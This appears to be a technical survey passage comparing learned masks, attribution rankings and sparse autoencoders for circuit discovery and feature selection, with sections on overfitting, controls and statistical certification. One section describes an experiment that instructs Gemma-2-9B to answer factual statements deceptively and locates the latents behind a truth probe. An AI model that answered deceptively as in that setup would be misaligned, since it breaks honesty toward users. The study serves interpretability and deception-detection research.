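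| Method | Error, 200 examples | Time | Error, 100,000 examples | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The mask was the only method with an error below about 0.69, which is what choosing at random between the two names would give. It matched the error of ACDC's circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges. More data helped the mask slightly but did not help EAP, so a lack of examples does not explain EAP's higher error.

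The advantage was smaller on easier tasks. With a single sentence template, or when the model only had to choose between "he" and "she", all three methods were fairly close unless the circuits were very small. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges separately works well enough when the task is simple.

EAP is also a weak baseline, because it uses only one gradient per edge. Bhaskar and colleagues did not include a stronger ranking based on integrated gradients.

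### Masks and rankings in MIB

The circuit track of MIB includes that stronger ranking, EAP-IG-inputs, which averages the gradient over five steps as the model's input moves from the second prompt to the original one. The learned mask is uniform gradient sampling (UGS), from Li and Janson. UGS gives each edge a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. During training, the edge's gate takes a random value between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ), and is otherwise exactly 0 or 1. An edge with θ at 0.5 therefore has a fractional gate a quarter of the time, while an edge with θ near 0 or 1 almost never does.

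Mueller and colleagues score each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The distance is the area between the curve and a flat line at 1, so lower is better. The performance ratio is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The table shows the three model-task combinations for which they report both methods.

| Method | GPT-2, names: distance | Ratio | Qwen-2.5, names: distance | Ratio | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice: distance | Ratio |
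| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.17 |

Measured by distance, the two methods tie in GPT-2 and almost tie on the same task in Qwen, but the ranking is clearly better on multiple-choice questions. This seems to contradict Bhaskar and colleagues' results. Even the simpler EAP ranking scores 0.03 in GPT-2.

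The way MIB averages over sizes may explain much of the disagreement. Circuits with more than 50% of the edges make up half of the area, and very small circuits hardly affect the score. A method that recovered nothing with 2% of the edges or fewer, and everything with 5% or more, would have a distance of 0.034, about the same as the scores in the table. Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits with 3.4% of the edges, so a tie in MIB could hide a large difference at that size.

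The two studies also measure different things. MIB's faithfulness metric depends only on the scores of two answers. A circuit could score "Mary" above "John" by the right amount and still give most of the probability to some unrelated word, which would raise the KL divergence. EAP's error of more than 3 suggests that this happened.

On the multiple-choice task, UGS lost almost entirely because its circuits preferred the right answer more strongly than the full model does. We can see this by combining its two scores. Both should come from the same circuits, because UGS ranks edges by probabilities, which are never negative. Let A be the area by which its curve rises above 1 and B the area by which it falls below. The ratio is then about 1 + A − B and the distance is A + B. With a ratio of 1.17 and a distance of 0.20, A is about 0.185 and B about 0.015. The circuits kept what was needed to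 answer the questions but dropped parts that weaken the preference for the right answer in the full model.

A high performance ratio doesn't always mean a better circuit, either. UGS is trained to match the full model, and a perfect match would give a faithfulness of 1 at every size and a ratio of about 1. The ranking's ratio is 1.85 in GPT-2 because it keeps edges that favour the right answer and leaves out those that oppose it.

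The mask may also have been at a disadvantage. Mueller and colleagues used one penalty and ranked the edges by θ to get circuits of different sizes, so training did not optimise each size separately. The multiple-choice task also has only 110 training examples and 50 test questions. Mueller and colleagues could not test the mask on larger models because it needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their graphics card. Bhaskar and colleagues spread Edge Pruning for CodeLlama-13B over 32 cards, and a run took about 35 hours.

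### Starting a mask from a ranking

A mask can start from unequal gates. In the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, Philipp Mondorf and co-authors started Edge Pruning from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. They also averaged three attribution rankings, and combined those three with the mask. Their results cover the same three combinations of model and task.

| Method | GPT-2, names: distance | Ratio | Qwen-2.5, names: distance | Ratio | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice: distance | Ratio |
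| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask started from a ranking | 0.03 | 2.37 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| Average of three rankings | 0.02 | 2.11 | 0.02 | 1.88 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Average of mask and rankings | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 | 0.04 | 1.19 |

The mask's distance on multiple-choice questions was 0.07, compared with 0.20 for UGS. A good starting point could explain the difference, since gates that start too low may close before their combined effect shows up in training. But the type of mask also changed, and there was no Edge Pruning run from ordinary starting values for comparison.

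The mask's distances were about the same as those of the ranking it started from, so further training helped little on this measure. Averaging the mask with the rankings gave the best multiple-choice distance, which suggests that the methods make partly different mistakes. However, the test has only 50 questions, and Arad and colleagues compare entries scored on the private test set with baseline figures that match those for MIB's public test set, so differences of one or two hundredths are not worth interpreting.

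### How much interactions matter in small sets

The usual explanation for a mask's advantage is that training accounts for interactions between features. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, tested a simple way to add interactions to a ranking. They did not train a mask, so their results bear only on this explanation, not on the advantage itself.

They worked with cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but have features that read from one layer and write to several later ones. Their basic method ranks features by attribution. A second version re-examines the features near the cut-off by patching each one together with eight top-ranked features. It raises that feature's score if the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. The table shows the KL divergence from the full model for different numbers of features.

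| Task and model | 50 features: basic | With interactions | 100: basic | With interactions | 200: basic | With interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Code documentation, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Code documentation, Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

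Accounting for interactions when choosing features reduced the error by 2 to 10% with 50 features and had almost no effect with 200. Chen and colleagues estimate that on the names task, 50 features chosen this way did as well as 75 chosen without interactions. This fits the idea that joint selection matters most when the set is small. A larger set has room for features with modest scores, so it includes many of the interacting features that a smaller set would leave out.

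The gain might be larger for a mask, because this method considers only pairs, and only features near the cut-off. A group of features that all have low scores would never reach the second step. Chen and colleagues also selected features separately for each prompt, whereas a mask normally selects one set for all prompts. With 200 features, faithfulness on the names task was still only 0.43 in Llama and 0.55 in Gemma, so the two versions converged well before either recovered the full behaviour.

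### Learned masks and the published indirect-object circuit

So far, none of the competing sets was chosen by hand. SHIFT compared a human selection with one based on labels, but both came from the same short list. Wang and co-authors' circuit for indirect object identification is a better candidate for a hand-chosen set, because they built it by studying the attention heads.

Bhaskar and colleagues checked how well Edge Pruning and ACDC agreed with the published circuit. They counted a head as part of a learned circuit if the circuit kept at least one of its edges, and measured how well each method separated the published heads from the rest. Edge Pruning did slightly better than ACDC on this measure, but it agreed slightly less well than ACDC with the hand-found circuit for another task, in which the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year.

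Agreement with a circuit found by hand is a poor measure of a learned circuit's quality. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that people tend to test components one at a time, so a published circuit can miss parts that only matter together. Their own method also finds different circuits when trained from different random starting points. They ran it from 12 starting points on each of three tasks, and the circuits for a task had similar errors. For most pairs, the shared edges made up 50 to 70% of all the edges in the two circuits combined, so two circuits of equal size would share about 67 to 82% of their edges. A learned circuit could therefore differ from the published one by a similar amount without being any worse.

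A direct test of whether a learned mask beats the hand-made circuit would keep the published heads, patch everything else, and measure the model's performance on new names and sentence templates. It would then do the same for a mask trained to keep the same number of heads. Bhaskar and colleagues' overlap test doesn't show which would perform better.

Comparisons between masks and rankings give some indirect evidence about how masks compare with hand-chosen sets. People often choose features from a ranked shortlist, so they never see the ones the ranking misses. If a mask finds useful features that a ranking leaves out, it has an advantage over those people too. But these comparisons don't measure how much a person improves or damages the shortlist afterwards, and they don't apply to someone who starts from a theory of how the model works.

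Circuits found by people may be incomplete, so some comparisons use models whose circuit is already known. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers that Tracr had compiled from short programs, and it recovered the correct circuit exactly in both. Mueller and colleagues trained a six-layer model to solve indirect object identification with a simplified circuit based on an earlier benchmark, InterpBench. They measured how often each method ranked an edge from that circuit above one outside it. A ranking that applies integrated gradients to the activations scored 0.81, higher than the learned mask, UGS, at 0.74. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71 and random edges 0.44.

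### A mask trained to reproduce a probe

A mask's relevance is limited by the output it learns to match. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained a mask to match a probe's output instead of the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and reply "True" or "False" to factual statements. The probe was a direction in the layer 20 activations that separates true statements from false ones.

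An SAE latent contributes to the probe's output in proportion to its activation and to how closely its direction aligns with the probe. The researchers trained gates to select latents whose contributions added up to the probe's output, and penalized the number of latents selected. The loss did not include the model's answers. They then removed the 16 latents with the highest gates and compared the effect with that of removing other sets of 16.

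| Latents removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected by the mask | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings below | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Largest gradient of the answer | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The mask flipped the most answers, although its training did not use the answers. This was possible because the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour. Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, only slightly more than removing the mask's 16 latents. If the probe had relied on a feature that only correlates with the real cause, as in Guo and colleagues' example, the same training could have selected that feature and nothing that drives the answers.

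Even in this experiment, the effect on the probe poorly predicts the effect on the answers. The latents that ranked high on both lists flipped twice as many answers as those most aligned with the probe, but changed the probe's output less than a third as much.

The results do not show that training a mask is better than ranking. The alignment ranking ignores how active a latent is, so it can select latents that are zero on most prompts, where removing them has no effect. The gradient ranking has the same problem, unlike attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the change in activation. The mask takes activations into account, but a ranking by activation times alignment would have done so too, without joint training, and might have done as well. Tiwari and colleagues also trained the mask on all of the deceptive prompts, and their held-out test covers only other sets.

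Removing the 16 latents that ranked high on both lists made the model more likely to say "False", whether or not the statement was true. The model's answer flipped on 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Flipped answers alone therefore don't show that the selected latents control honesty.

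## Checking that a selection is not overfitted to the benchmark

Every comparison so far relies on a benchmark score, and a selection can score well by fitting quirks of the benchmark. The usual safeguard is to test the selection on data that was not used to choose it. This is difficult in patching experiments because the same cities, sentence templates and layers tend to appear in both the training and the test data.

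### Four kinds of overfitting

A mask can overfit to its training pairs. It might include a latent that happens to push the output towards "Japan" when Tokyo replaces Paris but does nothing useful for other pairs. Scoring the mask on new pairs exposes this.

A mask can also overfit to the entities and templates in those pairs. Some SAE latents may respond to only one city. If the source is Tokyo, patching a latent for Tokyo can carry over "Japan" just as well as patching a latent for Japan. Only pairs with new cities reveal the difference, so testing on new pairs of the same cities isn't enough. A mask may also depend on the wording of the prompts, which only new templates reveal.

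Researchers can overfit their choice of layer and token position to the benchmark by trying many combinations and reporting the best. Even if each mask is sound, the best combination scores higher than the others partly by chance.

Finally, a whole field can overfit to a public benchmark. Each group adjusts its method until it beats the published scores, and drops the ideas that don't. After enough rounds, the remaining methods are fitted to that test set, even if every group kept its own training and test data separate.

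### Forty cities, 1,600 pairs

In their experiment on GPT-2 small, Chaudhary and Geiger put different pairs of cities in the training, validation and test sets, but the same city could appear in all three. Their 40 cities give 40 × 40 = 1,600 combinations of base and source for each target (country or continent). They used 70% of these (1,120 pairs) for training, 10% (160) for validation and 20% (320) for testing. They deliberately drew all three sets from the same distribution to give SAEs the best chance.

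When the pairs are split at random, each city is the base in about 28 training pairs and the source in about 28. A test city is almost certain to appear in the training set, so the test set contains new combinations of familiar cities.

This check matters most for DAS. In GPT-2 small, a full rotation has about 295,000 free parameters, and 40 activation vectors in a 768-dimensional space are almost certainly linearly independent, so for any labeling of the 40 cities, there is a direction along which their activations match the labels exactly. DAS is more constrained than this because a patch along that direction must also change the model's output in the right way. Still, the high DAS scores only show that a patch can separate country from continent for these 40 cities.

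The leak matters less for the comparison between SAEs and neurons. It probably favours SAEs, because their latents are more likely to be specific to one city, yet SAEs still did not outperform neurons.

### How many sets a mask can choose from

The more sets a method can choose from, the more likely one of them is to do well on the training pairs by luck. The following illustrative calculation, which is not a published result, estimates how large this effect could be.

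Suppose a mask selects 10 latents from an SAE with 16,384. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ such sets, so specifying one takes about 118 bits (answers to yes-or-no questions). For a single set fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on luck: the probability that its accuracy on n independent pairs exceeds its true accuracy by more than g is at most e^(−2ng²). With M possible sets, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most M times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for g gives

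g = √((ln M + ln 20) / 2n).

For 1,120 independent pairs, g is about 0.19. A set that works on 95% of the training pairs could therefore have a true accuracy of only 76%. The table lists g for other ways of choosing the set.

| How the set is chosen | Bits | Gap with 1,120 independent pairs | Gap with 40 independent observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One set, fixed in advance | 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
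| Best of 10 sets | 3.3 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Any 10 of 16,384 latents | 118 | 0.19 | No limit |
| Any set of 768 neurons | 768 | 0.49 | No limit |

The last column is included because pairs that share cities are not independent. If only the 40 cities are independent, there are at most 40 independent observations, and the formula gives a bound above 1 for the mask's gap. That bound is uninformative, because accuracy lies between 0 and 1 and the gap can never exceed 1.

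The formula gives the worst case. The real gap is probably much smaller, because gradient descent doesn't search every set for the one that scores best by chance. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the exact figures. Someone who writes down one set before the experiment can overfit almost not at all, and trying ten sets adds little risk. The risk is far greater with a learned mask, especially if it can select any number of features.

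With 320 independent test pairs that played no part in training, the gap is at most about 0.07 at the same confidence, however many sets the method could have chosen. A mask is therefore at no disadvantage if the training and test data are properly separated. If the test cities also occur in training, the bound holds at most for new pairs of the same cities.

### Maps that can fit almost any hypothesis

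A mask selects from a finite list, but DAS adjusts continuous parameters, so we can't simply count the options available to DAS. Very similar directions have very similar effects, which limits how much DAS can fit in practice. Non-linear maps are less limited in this way.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, patching can make any network appear to implement any algorithm if the map from activations to features can be arbitrarily complex. These assumptions include that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer can produce every possible output, and that the network solves the task.

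Roughly, an unrestricted map can determine which input produced an activation and encode that information in any coordinates. After a patch, the inverse map can compute the answer the hypothesis predicts and return an activation that makes the network output that answer. This is an extreme case of the risk described earlier for the non-linear extensions of DAS.

The theorem does not establish whether training would find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this by training reversible neural networks as maps on patching examples. One task was indirect object identification, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesis had a single variable, recording whether the names appeared in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Each patch replaced half of the map's coordinates at the middle layer.

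With the non-linear map, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size, which could not have been using the algorithm because they had learned nothing. The two smallest models still could not do the task after training, yet the map found a good though imperfect alignment in them too. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. With linear maps, the kind DAS uses, IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely but sometimes exceeded it.

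Much of this success depended on names that appeared in both the training and the evaluation data of the main experiment, although no sentence appeared in both. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for evaluation, the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it remained perfect, and the linear map still did reasonably well. Evaluating on new names therefore distinguished a network that could do the task from one that could not, which the original split had not done.

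A smaller experiment measured memorisation directly. The network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal, and the hypothesis was that it copied the first vector into a separate variable. With 1,000 training examples, the map could memorise them and reached an IIA of over 99% on those examples. With 1.28 million, it lacked the capacity to do so, and its IIA never exceeded 55% even on the training data, where guessing would give about 50%.

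Although a mask cannot compute an answer in this way, the basis it selects from can. If that basis is the output of a flexible non-linear map, the whole method is as flexible as the map itself, so the number of selected features does not show how much the method can fit.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In SAEBench's version of the RAVEL test, the mask is trained on labels that the people training the SAE never see. The mask could therefore score well by selecting a useful combination from many directions, even if no single direction means anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by preventing parts of an SAE from learning.

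They compared normal SAEs with three restricted kinds. In the frozen-decoder SAE, each latent's direction is random and fixed, and training changes only the encoder, which determines when the latent is active. In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder weights are random and fixed, and training changes only the thresholds and the decoder's directions. In the soft-frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder's directions start at random and can change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

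The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. The table gives averages over three random seeds for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of inputs. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept. The causal editing score is the average of the cause and isolation scores after training a mask.

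| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one on causal editing, and its latents were about as easy to describe. When one language model described each latent and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it, the accuracy was 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the trained one. Editing results were also similar for JumpReLU SAEs, which use a learned activation threshold. The soft-frozen version scored 0.74 and the trained one 0.72.

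No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, which qualifies the headline claim that random baselines match trained SAEs. The frozen decoder came closest on probing, but it scored only 0.55 on editing, where an empty patch scores about 0.5. Over all layers, models and baselines, Korznikov and colleagues found trained SAEs significantly better at causal editing in 20 of 30 comparisons. None of the six comparisons with the soft-frozen decoder was significant, but each used only three seeds. At layer 12, the scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, so the test could easily have missed a difference of 0.05.

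The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has virtually no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 with any given feature of the model, but a latent can be useful without such a close match. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore give every latent a strong component along a real feature while respecting the limit. When the researchers required a cosine of 0.95 with the random start, the editing score fell to 0.68, though a latent could still reach a cosine of 0.31 with such a feature.

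The other two settings, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, reveal little. All SAEs there, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, perhaps because the city's token no longer holds the relevant information at those depths. Chaudhary and Geiger similarly found that even DAS got worse after layer 7 of GPT-2 small, which they attribute to the model moving information about the city to other tokens. Similar scores at a layer where no edit works don't show that two SAEs are equally good.

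The layer 12 result shows that an editing score of about 0.72 is weak evidence for the meaning of individual latents. The patch shifts the activation by the sum of many selected directions, and that sum can encode which country a city is in even if each direction is mostly random. The score therefore supports a claim about the set, but a claim that one latent stands for "Japan" needs a separate test of that latent.

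A mask over near-random directions can work well on new data, so the result does not show that the masks overfitted. It also does not show that SAEs never find real features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

A separate test of feature recovery used artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

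### Splitting by entity and template

Researchers should split the cities before forming any pairs, to avoid leaks between the training and test sets. With 40 cities, setting aside 8 leaves 992 training pairs of two different cities and 56 test pairs. Another 512 pairs combine a training city with a test city and belong in neither set. A test on 56 pairs from 8 cities is noisy, but researchers can run the experiment five times, holding out a different group of 8 each time so that every city is in the test set once.

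Templates also need to be held out. Testing familiar and new cities with familiar and new templates gives four scores. If the score drops only for new cities, the mask probably relies on features of particular cities. If the score drops only for new templates, the mask depends on the wording. RAVEL's original experiments scored unseen entities and unseen prompts separately.

Error bars should also reflect the number of cities. A researcher can estimate them by repeatedly sampling cities at random with replacement and recomputing the score for the pairs among them. Resampling individual pairs would treat 320 pairs from 40 cities as 320 independent observations.

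### Hidden test sets

A private test set, like the one MIB uses, prevents entrants from tuning a method to the test examples. The organisers run each submission and return only a score.

Those scores still leak a little information about the test set. Suppose 100 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the organisers test each on the same 1,000 examples. If the methods make unrelated errors, the best will score about 74%. Anyone who builds on the winner is then relying partly on a lucky score. Limiting the number of submissions or occasionally replacing the test set reduces this problem.

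A hidden test set also can't reveal a weakness that its examples share with the training data. For example, if both use the same templates, a mask that depends on their wording will pass.

### Choosing the layer before the test

A researcher who trains a mask at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose the layer. If every layer has a true accuracy of 50% and the test uses 320 independent pairs, the best layer will score between 55 and 56% on average. Trying three token positions at each layer raises this to about 57%. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the inflation is probably somewhat smaller in practice.

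To avoid overfitting the selection to the benchmark, the researcher trains the masks on the training set, chooses the layer, token position and sparsity penalty on a validation set, and scores only the chosen combination on the test set. If the experiment rotates through several groups of test cities, the researcher must make this choice again for each group, without using the cities in that group.

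Showing scores for every layer requires wider error bars. A common correction divides the allowed 5% error rate by the number of layers. With 320 independent pairs, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of about 10 points on either side of each score, compared with about 8 for a single layer chosen in advance.

### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

Another way to detect overfitting is to run the whole procedure on a task where there is nothing to find. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced such tasks, called control tasks, for probes in 2019. Sutter and colleagues note that the CausalGym benchmark later applied the idea to causal interventions.

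Training a mask on false labels is a weak control if the labels are made by assigning each city a random country. A patched model will hardly ever answer "Brazil" when the source is Tokyo, whichever features the mask selects, so almost any mask would pass.

A more demanding version would toss a coin for each source city. If the coin lands heads, the patched model should give the source city's country, and if it lands tails, the model should keep the base city's country. A mask could score above 50% on new pairs of the same cities by selecting latents specific to the "heads" cities, but it should score about 50% on new cities. The difference between the two scores would measure how much selecting city-specific latents can raise the score.

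Untrained networks provide a similar control, as in the BERT probing study described earlier. This control is most useful for methods with continuous parameters. An untrained language model can't name Tokyo's country, and selecting some of its neurons won't change that, so a mask's low score on such a model is weak evidence against overfitting.

For masks over SAE latents, a trained model with a partly random SAE is the more relevant control. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data and with the same settings as the SAE under test, using several seeds where possible. They also advise interpreting the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

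### Repeated seeds and overlap

Retraining a mask from different starting values shows how much the selection depends on chance. Researchers should report the spread of the scores and how many features the runs share. In the SAE comparison, scores vary enough between seeds that a difference of 0.02 between two SAEs with one run each would be little evidence that one is better.

The overlap is informative only when compared with what chance would produce. Two random sets of 10 latents from 16,384 share 0.006 latents on average, so even one shared latent is unusual. But if two random masks each select 89% of the neurons, as the country mask in GPT-2 small does, about 80% of the neurons selected by either mask are selected by both, so an 80% overlap between masks this dense is no more than chance.

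Different runs may pick different features that work equally well on new cities, so low overlap between their masks doesn't necessarily mean that a mask has overfitted. Overfitting is the more likely explanation if the runs agree on the training pairs but differ on new cities.

Repeating the experiment on models trained from different seeds is a stronger test. Sutter and colleagues did this with five seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. One model never learned the task. Another learned it, but even the non-linear map failed to align with that model, probably because the map's training went wrong. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent.

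### Checking results while the experiment runs

Researchers often look at a score after 100 interventions, then after 500, and stop when the result seems clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they fix the number of interventions in advance. Each additional look increases the chance that they stop on a lucky run.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals calculated after every intervention, with a probability of at least 95% that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version divides the allowed 5% chance of error among the observations, with 3% for the first, 0.8% for the second, and less each time after that. This makes the intervals wider. After 1,000 interventions, the margin is about 0.095, compared with 0.043 for an ordinary Hoeffding interval.

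A second version is much more precise when the scores vary little. For each possible true average m, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out any m for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars.

Asiaee tested both versions on attention heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Each patch copied the heads' activations from a normal prompt into an altered one, and the score was the share of normal behaviour restored. For the full circuit of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 interventions to establish that the average score was at least 0.90, while the simpler method needed 1,875. Circuits with 3 to 13 heads all had average scores between 0.96 and 0.97.

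Researchers can also search for failures by sampling more often the types of intervention that seem to go wrong. To keep this from distorting the average, they weight each result by its original probability divided by its new one. Asiaee keeps drawing part of the sample from the original distribution, so no single result can receive a very large weight. This kind of sampling is more useful for finding failures than for certifying good results quickly. In the only speed comparison in the paper's main text, it took 131 interventions to certify a good result, compared with 64 for ordinary sampling.

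These guarantees apply only to a single score that the researcher specifies in advance. If they retrain the mask after a disappointing result, they need to test the new mask on fresh data or correct for the number of attempts. The result also depends on which interventions they test. In one of Asiaee's experiments on a network that recognises handwritten digits, a simplified version of the network matched the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

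A confidence sequence cannot correct for a bad split. If all the pairs come from the same 40 cities, running more interventions makes the estimate for those cities more precise but does not show whether the mask would work on other cities.

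## Testing whether the selected set is causally specific

A set of latents is causally specific if patching it changes the intended behaviour more than patching comparable sets does, and changes little else. Suppose patching ten latents reliably changes the country a model gives for a city, such as from France to Japan for Paris, even with cities and templates that weren't used to choose the latents. Overfitting is then unlikely, but the set may still not be specific. Other features in the same vector might also carry the country, or ten random latents might have almost as much effect. The patch might also change behaviour that nobody measured.

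### Patching the set, then everything else

The first test patches only the selected set and compares the result with patching the full vector. If the full patch produces "Japan" on 80% of pairs and the set produces it on 72%, the set accounts for most of what this location can transfer. If the set fails where the full patch succeeds, the set is missing something the output depends on. If both fail, the researcher has probably picked the wrong layer or token and learns nothing about the set.

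The second test patches the complement. The features in S keep their base values and everything else takes its source value:

h_comp = h_source − Σ (z_source,i − z_base,i) d_i, summed over the features i in S.

If S carries only the country, this patch should do the reverse of the first one. The model should still place Paris in France but give the city's language as Japanese and its continent as Asia. If it still answers "French", S probably holds some of the language information too.

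For the country itself, the two tests together have four possible outcomes. The table assumes that the full patch gives "Japan".

| Patching S gives | Patching the complement gives | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | France | S carries the country, and the rest of the vector does not |
| Japan | Japan | Either part can change the answer alone, so the information is redundant |
| France | Japan | The country is outside S |
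| France | France | The answer changes only if features in both parts change |

Circuit studies get their faithfulness score from a complement test. A high score rules out the second and third outcomes but doesn't distinguish the first from the fourth. A circuit can therefore be enough to preserve an answer even though patching the circuit alone would not change it.

With an SAE, the researcher also has to decide whether the reconstruction error belongs to the selected set or the complement. If both patches keep the base input's error, neither transfers any information in the source input's error, and the model can answer "France" in both tests for a reason unrelated to the latents. The formula above avoids this by taking the error from the source input, which makes the error part of the complement.

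### Random sets that match

The third test replaces S with random sets. S passes if it scores higher than nearly all of them on both cause and isolation. If random sets score as well, the score is probably due to the benchmark, the basis or the number of features patched, and the choice of features contributed little.

The random sets should roughly match the selected set in size, in how often their latents are active on the same kind of text, and in the length of the total shift, Σ (z_source,i − z_base,i) d_i. Most SAE latents are zero on any given input, so ten latents drawn without regard to activity will usually change nothing, and the selected set will easily have a larger effect. Shift length matters because if the selected latents move the activation six times as far as the random ones, a larger effect on the output is unsurprising. It is better to keep drawing random sets until the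 lengths are similar than to scale up the random patch, which would push latents to values they never normally take.

One random set is too few, because random sets vary. With n random sets, of which b do at least as well as the selected one, the probability of such a good rank by luck is at most

p = (1 + b) / (1 + n).

If none of 99 random sets matches the selected one, p is 0.01. With only four random sets, p can't fall below 0.2.

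A random set of the same size is a weak control when the selected set is very dense. The country mask in layer 1 of GPT-2 small patched about 70% of the active latents. A random 70% would include, on average, 70% of the latents in the mask, so the two patches would overlap heavily. If they also scored about the same, it would be fair to conclude that the mask has not narrowed down which latents represent the country.

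Random sets test the choice of latents, not the meaning of the latents' directions. The partly random SAEs described earlier test the directions.

### Causal sparse distillation

Random sets are central to causal sparse distillation (CSD), a method from two 2026 papers, *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* and *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*. CSD starts with a teacher, a DAS-style patch that already works and can use any directions in the activation space. It then trains a student to imitate the teacher using only a small number of latents from a fixed, pretrained SAE. The main result is the share of the teacher's effect that the student reproduces. A high share means that a few existing latents can produce much of the effect of the learned directions.

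*A Benchmarked Diagnostic* also tests whether the method selects the right features. Nobody knows which latents are the right ones in a real language model, so the paper uses 16 synthetic settings where the answer is known. Some include correlated distractors, which are features that vary together with the true ones but are not the cause. Among these distractors, a version of the method called CSD-L1 recovered the true features perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. DBM and a ranking by average difference in activation both failed.

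F1 combines precision, the share of selected features that are correct, with recall, the share of correct features that are selected. If there are five correct features and a mask selects all of them plus five distractors, precision is 50%, recall is 100%, and F1 is 0.67.

A ranking based on activations alone was likely to fail here, but DBM's failure is more surprising because DBM intervenes on the model. One likely reason is that DBM's main loss depends only on the answer. If a distractor doesn't affect later layers, patching it doesn't raise this loss, and only the sparsity penalty can close its gate. If the distractor's direction overlaps with a true feature's direction, patching it even lowers the loss. A student trained to copy the teacher's whole intervention gets more guidance, because each unnecessary latent adds a shift that is not in the teacher's intervention. The comparison also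 favours CSD because its teacher has already found the right subspace, while DBM starts with only the answers.

On real models, the results depended on the task. For the multiple-choice task MCQA, CSD's latents did better than random sets of the same size wherever the teacher worked well enough to be a valid reference and the SAE was suitable. On some RAVEL attributes, however, random sets of the same size recovered as much of the teacher's effect as the selected ones. Both papers conclude that recovering a large share of the teacher's effect is not, on its own, evidence of meaningful selection.

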